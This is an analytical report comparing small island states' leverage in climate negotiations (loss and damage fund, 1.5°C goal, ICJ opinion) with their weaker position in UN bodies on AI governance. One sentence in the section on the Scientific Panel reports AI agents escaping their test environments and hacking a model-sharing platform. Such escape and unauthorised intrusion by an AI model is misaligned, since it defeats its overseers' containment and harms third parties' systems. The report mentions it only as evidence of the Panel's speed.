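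Nepal requested $20 million, the most the fund allows for a single project. Its disaster authority put the physical damage and economic losses at $2.7 billion, of which the grant would cover about 0.7 percent, the figure given in Carbon Brief's *Nepal’s $20m ‘loss-and-damage’ claim only covers 0.7% of flood costs* (2026). The authority counted another $4.8 billion for recovery and reconstruction. The grant would cover about 0.4 percent of that amount, or about 0.3 percent of the combined $7.5 billion. The combined total may count some things twice, since a destroyed bridge is a loss and its replacement is a reconstruction cost. Nepal's climate negotiator, Raju Pandit Chhetri, told Carbon Brief that the request was for a rapid response and would be "a peanut" if it had to pay for rebuilding.

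The fund's board met on 22 October, 57 days after the flood in Nepal, and provisionally set aside $21.6 million, which probably includes a $1.6 million fee to the fund for overseeing the $20 million grant. Arasu (2026), in *UN climate fund promises $20 million for Nepal flood recovery*, calls this the fund's first payout, but CNA's *UN climate disaster fund moves to provide US$20 million in aid* (2026) notes that the money still needed final approval. By the end of September, Nepal had already received about $102 million from other donors at home and abroad, five times what the fund later offered.

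Eight weeks is slow for emergency relief, but Nepal fared better than the other applicants, which are all still waiting even though some applied months earlier. The fund's ordinary procedure has 11 steps. Its governing instrument allows payments immediately after a disaster, but the Lowy Institute notes that the fund had no separate track for emergencies. Nepal had missed the deadline for requests and needed an exception. Awale reports in *Not the best climate for climate finance* that the board approved the money reluctantly and with conditions. Maheshwar Dhakal, a senior official in Nepal's environment ministry, called the sum very small compared with the losses but thought it sent a significant message.

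Nepal's government described the money as compensation. Arabinda Misra, a professor at TERI University, told ThePrint that the fund deliberately does not pay compensation, since it involves no admission of fault, no formula linking payments to emissions and no enforceable claim. The islands therefore did not get most of what they had asked for in 1991, but the arrangement helps applicants because the board can act without settling whether climate change caused a disaster. Misra considered it too early to say that scientists had confirmed climate change as the cause of this flood, whereas the research group World Weather Attribution found that warming had weakened the ice and frozen ground that held the mountainside together. Lawyers could have spent years on that disagreement in a compensation claim.

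### The US withdrawal and the decision in Antalya

The United States left the fund's board in March 2025, shortly after Donald Trump returned to office. It had pledged only $17.5 million, about 2 percent of the total, so the fund lost little of the money it had expected. Under the 1991 formula, the United States would have paid something like 40 percent of the pool's costs, because around 1990 it accounted for roughly a third of the industrialised countries' output and more than two-fifths of their carbon dioxide. For a fund of today's size, that share would be over $300 million.

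Leaving was also easy because the fund cannot set mandatory contributions or penalise a government that stops paying, and the United States kept its influence over the World Bank, which holds the fund's money. Other donors have stayed but been cautious. In July 2026 developed countries on the board rejected a pledging event for that year and opposed a text "urging" new contributions. They preferred "encouraging", but lost that argument because the COP had already used "urge" in 2023.

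COP31 failed to adopt a cover decision, but it did adopt guidance for the fund. The EU, Canada, the UK and New Zealand had at first argued that the fund needed no guidance. The Arab Group and the Philippines wanted the board to develop a way of paying out quickly after a disaster, and China wanted a deadline for it. A first draft asked for this explicitly, but the co-chairs removed the request after governments disagreed. Hong (2026) reports in *Loss and damage negotiations expose continuing divide over finance* that the COP instead welcomed the emergency meeting on Nepal and encouraged the board to learn from it when designing the fund's long-term model. The LDCs had wanted the text to call for substantial new grants from developed countries. An earlier draft had only recognised the importance of adequate and predictable resources, and the final text left that out too.

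Saudi Arabia opposes the islands on fossil fuels, but on the fund's board it pushed hardest for the word "urging", and its support helps them. It has an obvious interest in describing climate finance as a duty of developed countries, since this keeps oil exporters off the list of those who must pay.

### Recognition, an institution or a transfer

So far, the islands have mainly won an institution. The fund is an operating entity of the treaty's financial mechanism and answers to the COP, according to UNFCCC's *Fund for responding to Loss and Damage*, so it would be hard for a few donors to close. It also produces the kind of cost figures that Gurresø found missing in 2022. Governments of 119 countries have submitted costed requests, and in July Pakistan's board member cited the requests' $2.8 billion total when arguing that new pledges were overdue.

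The island states have also won recognition from governments that some climate harm is beyond adaptation and that poor countries should get help with it. Rich governments have not accepted that they owe the money, and they secured explicit wording to that effect in Paris and again in Sharm el-Sheikh. Each therefore decides for itself how much to give.

The fund has hardly begun to transfer resources. It is also uncertain how much of the $822 million donors would have given as aid anyway. Aid from the main donor countries fell by 23 percent in 2025, and a government can easily move money from one budget line to another and announce it as a pledge. The sceptics' prediction that islands get less as the burden on large states grows fits the fund better than it fits the 1.5°C goal. Rich states resisted a formula for three decades and then accepted a fund without one. The board is now preparing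 the first replenishment, a formal round of new donor pledges. Developed countries did not want the July decision to include options for speeding it up.

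## Whether the climate wins changed what large emitters do

The loss and damage fund has barely begun to pay out, so the 1.5°C goal is the better test of the sceptics' claim that the islands won only wording. The goal did not require any government to cut its emissions by a set amount, but after 2015 officials, campaigners and judges used it to assess national policies, which could have influenced governments indirectly. Any effect on emissions is much harder to find.

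### From a special report to net-zero dates

In October 2018 the IPCC published the special report that the Paris conference had requested. The report compared the effects of 1.5°C and 2°C of warming in detail, which had not been possible in 2015. It projected that coral reefs would decline by a further 70 to 90 percent at 1.5°C and by more than 99 percent at 2°C, and that the sea would rise about 10 centimetres less by 2100 at 1.5°C than at 2°C.

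The IPCC's Special Report on Global Warming of 1.5°C also set out what that limit meant for emissions. Human-caused warming roughly stops once people remove as much carbon dioxide from the air as they add, which is called net zero. On pathways that kept warming to 1.5°C with little or no overshoot, net emissions fell by about 45 percent between 2010 and 2030 and reached zero around 2050, compared with around 2070 on the 2°C pathways. An energy ministry can plan for a date much more easily than for a global temperature.

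Several governments soon adopted the 2050 date. In the month the report came out, the UK asked its official advisers to review its long-term target, and in 2019 it replaced a planned 80 percent cut in emissions with net zero by 2050. The EU, Japan, South Korea and Canada also chose 2050, while China chose 2060 and India 2070. By the end of 2021, countries with net-zero targets made up roughly nine-tenths of the world economy.

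The islands can't take all the credit for net zero, because the Paris Agreement already called for a balance between emissions and removals in the second half of the century. But the 1.5°C goal probably brought the net zero date forward. Under a 2°C goal alone, a rich country could have promised net zero by 2070 and called that consistent with the science.

### National pledges and domestic courts

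Each party to the Paris Agreement submits a pledge, formally called a nationally determined contribution, every five years. At COP28 in 2023, governments concluded their first review of collective progress and encouraged one another to align their next pledges with limiting warming to 1.5°C. This wording did not oblige them to do so, and the pledges that followed fell far short of that goal.

Judges in some countries gave the temperature goal more force. In 2021 Germany's Constitutional Court ruled that the country's climate law, which relied on the Paris goal, left too much of the emissions cuts until after 2030. Within months, parliament moved Germany's net-zero date from 2050 to 2045. Also in 2021, a Dutch court ordered Shell to cut its emissions by 45 percent by 2030, close to the IPCC's figure for global cuts. An appeal court set the order aside in 2024 because it could not derive a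 percentage for one company from the global figure.

### The law of the sea opinion

Small islands also took the question to international courts. In 2021 Antigua and Barbuda and Tuvalu founded a commission of small island states, largely to ask the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea for an advisory opinion. The tribunal accepts questions from bodies whose founding treaty authorises them to ask, so the two countries did not need any large emitter's consent.

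In May 2024 the tribunal confirmed that greenhouse gas emissions count as pollution of the sea, and that parties to the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea must prevent, reduce and control them. The United States has never joined the convention.

### Vanuatu's case at the International Court of Justice

The International Court of Justice (ICJ) is the UN's main court. It settles disputes between states and gives non-binding advisory opinions on questions from UN bodies. The climate case began in 2019 with law students on a Pacific island, according to Northeastern University School of Law's *UN General Assembly Adopts Resolution Endorsing Advisory Opinion on Climate Change* (2026). Carbon Brief's *ICJ* puts their number at 27. Vanuatu's government took up their campaign.

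Vanuatu could not have sued the largest emitters, because the International Court of Justice can hear a dispute only if both sides accept its jurisdiction, and neither the United States nor China has done so in general. A request for an advisory opinion needs only a majority in the UN General Assembly. Vanuatu gathered so much support that the Assembly adopted its request in 2023 without opposition. At a COP, where countries decide by consensus, one determined oil exporter might have blocked it.

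The Assembly asked the International Court of Justice what states must do to protect the climate, and what legal consequences follow if they cause significant harm. IISD's briefing *International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on the Obligations of States* (2025) counts 91 written statements, more than in any earlier advisory case. At the hearings in December 2024, 96 states and 11 organisations spoke, some of the states for the first time in that court. The court allowed both AOSIS and OPEC to take part.

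The judges answered unanimously on 23 July 2025. They acknowledged that the Paris Agreement presents "well below 2°C" as the goal and 1.5°C as an additional effort, but they called 1.5°C the parties' "primary agreed temperature goal". Under the law of treaties, governments can settle a treaty's meaning by later agreement, and the judges found such an agreement in COP decisions that refer to 1.5°C, including the 2023 review. Those references had looked repetitive when delegates adopted them, but together they made up for much of the weak wording the islands had accepted in Paris. Consensus helped the islands here because the court could treat a decision nobody had blocked as the view of all the parties.

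The judges then limited how freely governments can choose their pledges. Each pledge must represent the country's highest possible ambition, and together the pledges must be capable of limiting warming to 1.5°C. The standard is stricter for countries with large past emissions and more developed economies. Governments must also do their best to carry out their pledges, although missing a target is not automatically a breach.

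States also have duties under customary international law, which binds them whether or not they have signed a particular treaty. They must try to prevent significant harm to the environment and must cooperate to protect it. In the full opinion, published by the United Nations, the judges found no conflict between the climate treaties and other law, and no sign that governments had meant one to replace the other. They therefore rejected some governments' argument that the treaties, as careful compromises, displaced these older duties. A state that leaves the climate treaties keeps its customary duties, and if it does not cooperate in some equivalent way, it has the full burden of showing that its policies comply.

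The opinion helps the islands less on reparation than some headlines implied. A state may commit a wrongful act by granting licences for fossil fuel exploration, subsidising fossil fuels or failing to regulate the companies that burn them, and the remedies include restitution and compensation. But the judges held no country responsible. A claimant would still have to show a sufficiently direct link between its losses and one state's wrongful act, which is difficult when almost every country has contributed to the warming.

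The judges also found that the ordinary rules on responsibility apply to small islands as they do to any other injured state. They declined to treat "polluter pays" as part of the applicable law, because the climate treaties do not contain the principle and states have not accepted it as a general rule between themselves. The principle may still embarrass governments, but an island could not win a case on it alone.

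Two of the findings help islands without requiring anything of large emitters. Countries do not have to redraw their established maritime zones as their coasts retreat, which protects the fishing income of several atoll states. A state that loses its territory also would not necessarily lose its statehood.

### The General Assembly's response

Vanuatu returned to the General Assembly with a resolution welcoming the opinion. It acted for a group that included the Marshall Islands, Barbados, Kenya and the Netherlands, according to the Vanuatu Prime Minister's Office's *UN General Assembly Adopts Resolution On ICJ Advisory Opinion on Climate Change* (2026). Arab News' *UN votes to support strong action on climate change* (2026) reports that the United States tried to stop the resolution before the vote. The Assembly adopted it on 20 May 2026 by 141 votes to 8, with 28 abstentions.

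The resolution calls the opinion "an authoritative contribution to the clarification of existing international law", as quoted in IISD's *UN Initiates Follow-up to ICJ Opinion on Climate Change*. It is not binding, and its sponsors toned it down under pressure from major emitters, according to The Jordan Times' *UN members reinforce nations' climate change obligations* (2026). The advocacy group Climate Rights International welcomed the vote but called the resolution flawed, and its *UN* (2026) notes that the follow-up process may not assess whether countries comply or determine who is responsible. The islands obtained a demanding legal standard, but the UN will not use this process to check whether large emitters meet it.

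### Emissions and projected warming

The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) compares emissions with the Paris goal each year. Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026) reprints the summary of UNEP's October 2026 report, which puts world emissions in 2025 at 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. That was about 0.1 billion tonnes less than in 2024, far too small a difference to be sure of. Carbon dioxide from fossil fuels rose again, but emissions from land use fell enough to offset the rise, partly because 2024 had been an exceptional year for wildfires. Over the past decade, 63 countries cut their emissions by a combined 1.8 billion tonnes, while 124 countries increased theirs by 7.2 billion.

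Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) puts long-term warming at 1.3°C in 2024 and projects that it will cross 1.5°C around 2030. The year 2024 was itself more than 1.5°C warmer than pre-industrial times, but scientists judge the Paris goal by averages over decades. Climate Analytics, one of the two institutes behind Climate Action Tracker, advises small islands, but the tracker's projections are close to the UNEP projections reported in Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026).

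| If governments... | UNEP, October 2026 | Climate Action Tracker, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| continue with current policies | 2.8°C by 2100 | 2.7°C by 2100 |
| also meet their pledges for 2030 and 2035 | 2.6°C | 2.6°C |
| also meet their binding long-term targets | no figure | 2.1°C |
| meet every target they have announced, including net zero | no figure | 1.9°C |

The pledges for 2030 and 2035 lower Climate Action Tracker's warming projection only from 2.7°C to 2.6°C, while promises for later decades lower it further to 1.9°C. The 1.5°C goal most clearly influenced those later promises, which are the easiest for governments to leave to their successors.

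About two-thirds of countries have submitted new pledges. UNEP estimates that if governments carry them out in full, world emissions will fall by 11 to 15 percent between 2025 and 2035, but its pathway back to 1.5°C requires a fall of 45 percent. This would leave a gap of 16 billion tonnes in 2035. The gap would have been 25 billion under the pathway UNEP used a year earlier, which assumed that cuts began in 2020. The new pathway allows a higher peak in temperature, so the smaller gap does not show that governments are doing more.

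### Accepting that the limit will be crossed

At COP30 in November 2025, governments agreed to limit the size and length of any overshoot of 1.5°C, which came close to admitting that one would happen. That month, in *With Costs Falling, Investments Rising, Renewables Are ‘Rewriting the Rules’ of Energy*, Guterres (2025) relayed scientists' view that a temporary overshoot was now inevitable. In September 2026, the UN published a plan for getting back below 1.5°C. *Global warming will exceed limit, UN says* (ABC News, 2026) described the plan as a "strategic retreat".

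UNEP estimates that, on the best pathway still open, warming would peak at 1.7°C to 1.8°C, with about an even chance of returning to 1.5°C by 2100. This would require removing roughly 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air this century, about eight years of current emissions. UNEP is not sure that anyone can remove that much.

The goal therefore still formally stands, since neither AOSIS's original demand nor the Paris wording ruled out a temporary overshoot. But a return to 1.5°C in 2100 would come too late for some places. The sea may rise by another 5 to 10 centimetres by 2050, a rise that scientists expect to double flooding across the Indian Ocean and the tropical Pacific. Health Policy Watch's *World Has Missed 1.5°C Warming Target, UN Declares* quotes the UN's warning that for low-lying islands "the collapse of habitability has already begun".

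### The United States leaves

The United States is the world's second-largest emitter and has emitted more than any other country over time, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program. It left the Paris Agreement during Trump's first term and rejoined in February 2021 under Joe Biden, who promised to cut emissions by at least half. The United Nations treaty notice *United States of America* (2025) records a second withdrawal, which took effect on 27 January 2026.

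On 7 January 2026 Trump went further and ordered the United States out of 66 international organisations and treaties, including the UNFCCC itself and the IPCC, according to WRI's *STATEMENT* (2026). The UNFCCC exit takes effect on 27 February 2027, according to the United Nations' *United States of America* (2026). The United States will then no longer be able to block COP decisions. That may make some texts easier to adopt, but they will cover a smaller share of the world's emissions.

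Climate Action Tracker estimates that removing the American pledge and net-zero target adds 0.06°C to 0.07°C to projected warming in 2100. This estimate excludes the policies that the United States has dropped and reversals in Canada and New Zealand. Progress in other countries has roughly offset these, and Climate Action Tracker concludes that climate action as a whole has stalled for five years.

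The United States withdrew from the Paris Agreement even though the agreement let it choose its own target and imposed no penalty for missing it. This only partly fits the sceptical view that strong states leave agreements that become burdensome. Weakening a text to keep a large emitter in the agreement may therefore gain the islands little if that country's next government objects to the whole process.

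### How much of the change came from the goal

Projected warming has fallen since 2015, when national pledges implied about 3°C, but projections also change for reasons unrelated to what governments do. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025, Key Messages* (2025) lowered the estimate under current policies from 3.1°C to 2.8°C in one year. About a third of the drop came from a new method of calculation, according to Inside Climate News' *New UN Report Warns of Lagging Climate Action*. In 2026 Climate Action Tracker's estimate rose by 0.1°C, mostly because researchers had updated their data.

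Emissions are a more direct measure. They grew by 1.7 percent a year between 1990 and 2015 and by 0.8 percent a year after that, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). If the earlier rate had continued, emissions in 2025 would have been about 9 percent, or some 5 billion tonnes, higher. This is a rough estimate of the whole slowdown, and the 1.5°C goal can explain only part of it. China's industrial boom, for example, was already slowing before the Paris conference.

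Cheap solar power explains another part. Solar and wind have grown faster than even the most optimistic forecasts since 2015, and clean electricity met all the growth in world demand in 2025. Solar panels became cheap largely because Germany subsidised them from 2000 and Chinese factories then produced them on a huge scale, and both began long before governments adopted the 1.5°C goal. Later net-zero targets may have increased demand for panels and pushed prices down further, so the effect of technology cannot be fully separated from the effect of the goal.

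The 1.5°C goal's effect on national policy is also hard to isolate. UNEP sees evidence that climate policies reduce emissions, but governments would have adopted many of them to meet a 2°C limit, to clean up city air or to import less fuel. Neither UNEP's projections nor Climate Action Tracker's attribute any share of the improvement to the 1.5°C goal. To estimate that share, researchers would need to know what governments would have done under an agreement that mentioned only 2°C. They have no obvious comparison group, because nearly every country joined the same agreement at about the same time.

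The best evidence of an effect comes from individual countries. In the UK, one can trace the steps from the 1.5°C goal to the IPCC's report, then to the official advisers and a new law. In Germany, a court ruling that relied on the Paris goal led parliament to bring the net-zero date forward by five years. Both cases changed the governments' legal commitments, but both governments already favoured climate action, and the two countries together produce only 2 or 3 percent of the world's emissions. In Antalya, 11 years after they let the 1.5°C goal through, Saudi Arabia and Russia were still resisting any mention of fossil fuels.

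## Whether the UN's AI forum gives small states the same hold on decisions

The review of the 2°C limit, the 1.5°C goal and the loss and damage fund all began as texts that governments jointly adopted at a COP. Other governments wanted those texts and needed the islands' agreement to adopt them, which gave the islands bargaining power. The UN's forum on AI, the Global Dialogue, is also open to every state, but it has not adopted any texts so far and has little power to adopt them.

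### What the Global Dialogue can do

In August 2025 the General Assembly created the Dialogue and a scientific panel through resolution 79/325, which limits both to non-military AI. The resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (UN General Assembly, 2025), describes the Dialogue as "a platform to discuss international cooperation". It meets once a year for at most two days, alongside a larger UN event. The President of the Assembly appoints two co-chairs for each meeting, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. The co-chairs choose the main topics and afterwards write a summary, which governments neither negotiate nor adopt.

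The ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia to the UN chaired the Dialogue's first meeting, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. According to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, 163 countries sent delegations and more than 3,000 people took part. Other accounts put the number of countries between "over 100" and all 193 UN members, but CADE was reporting on the co-chairs' own summary. Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* describes the choice of two fairly small countries as an effort to shift influence away from the Western governments that usually dominate such forums. ITU, the UN agency that helps run the Dialogue, promised that developing countries would have "full standing to shape outcomes".

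The outcome was very general. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas in which the co-chairs saw views converging:

- AI is promising but has wide-ranging effects that governments need to weigh.
- Gaps in computing power, data and skills shape which countries can develop and govern it.
- Human rights, and children in particular, need protection.
- No government or company can govern AI alone.

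Few governments would object to any of this, and none has to change what it does as a result. Expectations had been modest. In its statement to the meeting, *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), the European Union proposed measuring success by the clarity of the discussion and participants' willingness to keep working together.

The second meeting, in New York in May 2027, could matter more to small states because it involves a negotiated text. Under the resolution, its co-chairs must consult governments "to agree on common understandings on priority areas" for AI governance. These would feed into the Assembly's review of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement in which governments first promised to set up the Dialogue and the panel. The resolution sets no voting rule for the common understandings, so the co-chairs will probably look for wording that nobody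 opposes. A small state would then have some power to block wording by objecting, but so would the United States, and the result would not be binding.

*Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026) recommended using the months between the two meetings to prepare more structured proposals. There may not be a third meeting. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts at a discussion in July thought the Dialogue had a mandate to meet only once more. The resolution refers to annual meetings, but it names venues only for 2026 and 2027. It leaves the Assembly to consider whether to continue the meetings as part of the review, in the session that opens in September 2027.

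### The Scientific Panel

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. More than 2,600 people applied. The Secretary-General proposed a complete list, with no more than two people of any nationality, and the Assembly appointed everyone on it. The Panel writes one report a year, which must be relevant to policy but not recommend any. It also writes shorter briefs when it thinks they are needed.

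The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) lists three members from AOSIS countries (Cabo Verde, St Kitts and Nevis, and Singapore) and four from LDCs (Burkina Faso, Ethiopia, Senegal and Uganda). Together they make up 17.5 percent of the Panel, less than half of the two groups' share of UN membership. The United States, China and Germany have two members each. No Panel member represents a government, so the count is a better guide to which problems the Panel is likely to notice than to any country's power.

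Guterres said the Panel would let states engage "on an equal footing" whatever their technological capacity, according to Newsday. But the Panel's own report finds that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models or to take a meaningful part in governing them. A shared report gives delegates from small islands the same facts as American delegates, who can also contact the AI laboratories directly.

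Governments have less control over the Panel than over the IPCC, whose summaries they approve line by line. No government can strike out a Panel finding, as opponents of the 1.5°C line did in Yokohama, but a small state such as St Lucia would also have had no opportunity to ask for the line. The Panel can also work much faster. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026) describes a brief the Panel issued in September on OpenAI agents that had escaped their test environments in July and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The IPCC took almost three years to deliver its report on 1.5°C.

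The Panel has only a loose connection to the Dialogue. It presented its report in Geneva, but its co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought this would politicise the evidence. Finlay and Costa Rica's technology minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, who led the Geneva discussions on safety, complain in *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* (Finlay, 2026) that the scientists and the diplomats work on separate tracks. They want a formal channel between the two before May.

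In the climate talks, the Structured Expert Dialogue fed into a review that governments had already promised. Under the AI resolution, the Assembly is to exchange views with the Panel's two co-chairs up to twice a year. A well-prepared island delegate could use these sessions to put an awkward fact on the record, as Singapore did in the climate talks, but no pending decision would depend on it.

### How states have voted

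The Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 without a vote. Six months later, on 12 February 2026, it met to appoint the Panel's members, and the United States asked for a recorded vote. The American delegate called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records the result as 117 to 2, with only Paraguay and the United States against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine supported the Panel but objected to its Russian member.

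At a COP, an American objection might well have stopped the appointments, since the COP's president would have had to overrule the world's largest economy or drop them. The Assembly can decide by vote, so the United States was outvoted. It still went to Geneva in July, but sent a White House adviser rather than a minister.

States benefit from a voting rule only if they vote. In the February count, 72 of the UN's 193 members had no recorded vote, and small missions often have too few staff to attend every meeting. A country also loses its vote in the Assembly if it falls two years behind on its contributions. At the February meeting, the Assembly noted that Ghana, Togo and St Vincent and the Grenadines had paid enough of their arrears to fall below that limit. Togo is a least developed country, and St Vincent belongs to the Alliance of Small Island States.

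The February majority did not hold for a more contentious text. On 25 November a committee open to every UN member approved a Russian draft on the UN's role in AI by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* reports that the United States thought the draft favoured particular technologies. The EU objected to it as an attempt to influence a separate UN process before the substantive talks had begun. Canada, Australia and New Zealand had mainly procedural complaints. Zambia, a least developed country, abstained because nobody had secured the money for poor countries to take a meaningful part in the second Dialogue.

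Some of the opposition was probably to Russia as a sponsor. But the EU, the islands' most useful ally on 1.5°C, voted with the United States this time. In the climate talks, the High Ambition Coalition gained much of its strength by breaking up the division between rich and developing countries. The explanations of vote in November suggest that a similar division has emerged over AI.

### Where the islands' tactics have nothing to work on

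| Feature | Climate talks | UN bodies on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Legal base | Treaties that bind the states that join them | A General Assembly resolution |
| Power to adopt decisions | The COP adopts them by consensus | None in the Dialogue; the Assembly can vote on recommendations |
| Review cycle | Yearly meetings, with new pledges and a collective review every five years | Yearly meetings, planned only as far as 2027, with no pledges to review |
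| Role of science | The COP can request IPCC reports and tie its reviews to them | The Panel chooses its subjects and presents its report for discussion |
| Finance | Several funds for developing countries, and support for their delegates to attend | Existing UN budgets and voluntary donations |

Many of the islands' best moves involved attaching a condition to a decision that others wanted, such as the 2°C goal at Cancún. The Dialogue makes no such decisions, so small states cannot do the same there.

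Pakistan got funding for loss and damage onto the COP's agenda in 2022 by requesting an item. In the Dialogue, two co-chairs choose the topics, and governments can only suggest them. Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) reports that participants in a meeting after Geneva asked for more transparency about how the organisers shape the agenda. A state could circulate a draft treaty in Geneva, as Nauru and AOSIS did in the climate talks in 1994, but there would be no negotiation in which other governments had to respond to it.

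The islands also benefited from having 1.5°C mentioned in successive COP decisions, which the International Court of Justice treated as evidence of what the parties had agreed. A summary written by two ambassadors is much weaker evidence because no government has accepted its wording. A state can ignore any sentence it dislikes in such a summary, whereas Saudi Arabia had to fight over individual words in the climate texts.

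Some tactics from the climate talks still work. The 163 delegations in Geneva could look for allies who shared their concerns, much as a few small states did in Malé in 1989, before there was a climate treaty. An ambassador from an island or a least developed country could become the developing-country co-chair and share control of the topics. Small states can also take a proposal to the General Assembly, which is how Vanuatu obtained its request for an advisory opinion on climate change.

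But attending costs money. The resolution asks UN offices to support both bodies from existing resources and encourages donors to pay for travel from developing countries. Finlay and Bogantes Zamora want a dedicated trust fund like the one that supports the IPCC. Without one, a small state's finance ministry has to decide whether a two-day discussion is worth the air fares.

### What 74 votes can do

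AOSIS has 39 members, but two of them, the Cook Islands and Niue, are parties to the climate treaty and not UN members, which leaves 37. All 45 countries on the UNFCCC's list of LDCs are UN members. Eight countries are in both groups: Comoros, Guinea-Bissau, Haiti, Kiribati, São Tomé and Príncipe, Solomon Islands, Timor-Leste and Tuvalu. Together the groups include 37 + 45 − 8 = 74 UN members, or 38 percent of the UN's 193. That total falls by one whenever a country outside AOSIS leaves the LDC list.

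| Rule, if all 193 members vote | Votes needed to pass a text | Position of the 74 |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus | No formal objection | Any one of them can object, as can any of the other 119 |
| Simple majority | 97 | 23 votes short |
| Two-thirds | 129 | 55 votes short, but able to block, since 65 votes are enough |

The General Assembly decides most questions by simple majority and those it considers especially important by two-thirds. It often adopts texts without a vote, but an objecting state cannot insist on consensus, as the United States found in February. Consensus would protect a small state only where no vote can be called, such as in the consultations planned for 2027.

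Actual votes are easier to win than the table suggests, because the Assembly counts only votes for and against. In February, 119 members voted for or against, so 60 votes would have been a majority. In November, 136 did, so 69 were enough, and the 74 could have outvoted the 57 opponents on their own if they had voted together. The Russian draft got 58 percent, so it would have failed under a two-thirds rule.

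They evidently did not all vote the same way. The 79 countries in favour included Russia, Mexico and presumably several other large developing countries, so a fair number of the 74 must have abstained, opposed the draft or stayed away. The 74 have never organised as a group on AI, and Singapore, which has a thriving technology industry, has no obvious reason to want the same rules as Burkina Faso.

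A bigger problem is that Assembly resolutions of this kind are recommendations, so winning a vote doesn't oblige anyone to regulate a model. The Security Council can issue binding orders, but the United States and China can each veto its decisions. On 23 September 2026, the Council held its first meeting devoted to safety risks from increasingly capable AI, where Kratsios warned that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global ...".

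### An AI treaty with a compute threshold

If the global framework that Guterres wants within a year ever became a binding treaty, governments would have to decide when it took effect. The Paris Agreement could take effect only once at least 55 parties had joined and those parties together produced at least 55 percent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. The emissions condition reassured large emitters that they would not be bound while their competitors stayed out.

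If an AI treaty used the same test with compute in place of emissions, the 74 small and poor states could meet the 55-party requirement on their own, with 19 to spare. But the Panel's report estimates that the United States has 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 leading AI supercomputers and China has 15 percent. Other countries share the remaining 10 percent, and most of that belongs to richer countries outside the two groups.

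| States that join | Number of parties | Share of compute | Does the treaty take effect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 74 islands and LDCs | 74 | Under 10% | No |
| Every UN member except the United States and China | 191 | 10% | No |
| Every UN member except the United States | 192 | 25% | No |
| Every UN member except China | 192 | 85% | Yes |
| The United States and any 54 others | 55 | At least 75% | Yes |

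The United States could therefore stop the treaty alone, but China could not. Even if the United States added no computing power, all other countries together would need about 3.7 times what they have now to reach 55 percent without it. These shares cover only the largest clusters and will change. They would also differ depending on whether the treaty counted data centres by location or by owner, because American companies build abroad, but the 74 would be far below the threshold either way.

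In the climate talks, no country had this much power over the result. When governments were joining the Paris Agreement, China produced about 20 percent of the emissions counted towards the test and the United States about 18 percent. The other parties could in theory have reached 55 percent without them, though almost all would have had to join. China and the United States both joined in September 2016, and the agreement took effect two months later.

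The Kyoto Protocol is a closer parallel. Its second condition for taking effect was ratification by industrialised countries that produced at least 55 percent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions. After the United States, which had about 36 percent, withdrew, the remaining countries could not reach the threshold without Russia, which had 17 percent. Russia ratified in 2004, after the EU agreed to support its entry into the World Trade Organization. A threshold based on capability gives bargaining power to whoever has enough capability to block the treaty, and small states have none.

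They could propose a treaty without a compute threshold. The treaty banning nuclear weapons needed only 50 ratifications and took effect in 2021, although no nuclear-armed state had joined. The 74 could bring an AI treaty with the same requirement into force by themselves. Their treaty might help establish a norm, but it would not bind the governments that host frontier developers.

### The White House accord and the Paris Call

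Frontier developers made their most specific recent promises at a meeting to which the UN was not a party. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies signed an accord at the White House. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) lists the executives who attended: Elon Musk of SpaceX, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google and Jensen Huang of Nvidia.

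Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that the companies agreed to internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord is voluntary for now, but Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering giving it legal force, and that the audits are to be both internal and external. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". That is a little harsh, since an external audit is more than self-policing if the auditor is independent. Reuters reported on 3 December that the companies had until the end of the month to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors, and that minimum standards for internal controls were due by 31 January 2027.

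Six weeks after the accord, on 9 November, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, 2026) names France and Canada among the countries and OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft among the companies. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines and no common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

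The White House accord covers more of the leading American developers and sets dates. The Paris Call involves several governments, and its incident alerts could be more useful to a state that cannot test models itself, provided the alerts reach countries that didn't sign. An audit in California may also protect people in Kiribati, because the same models are used in both places. But Kiribati had no part in deciding what the auditors should look for, and it cannot make the companies keep their commitments.

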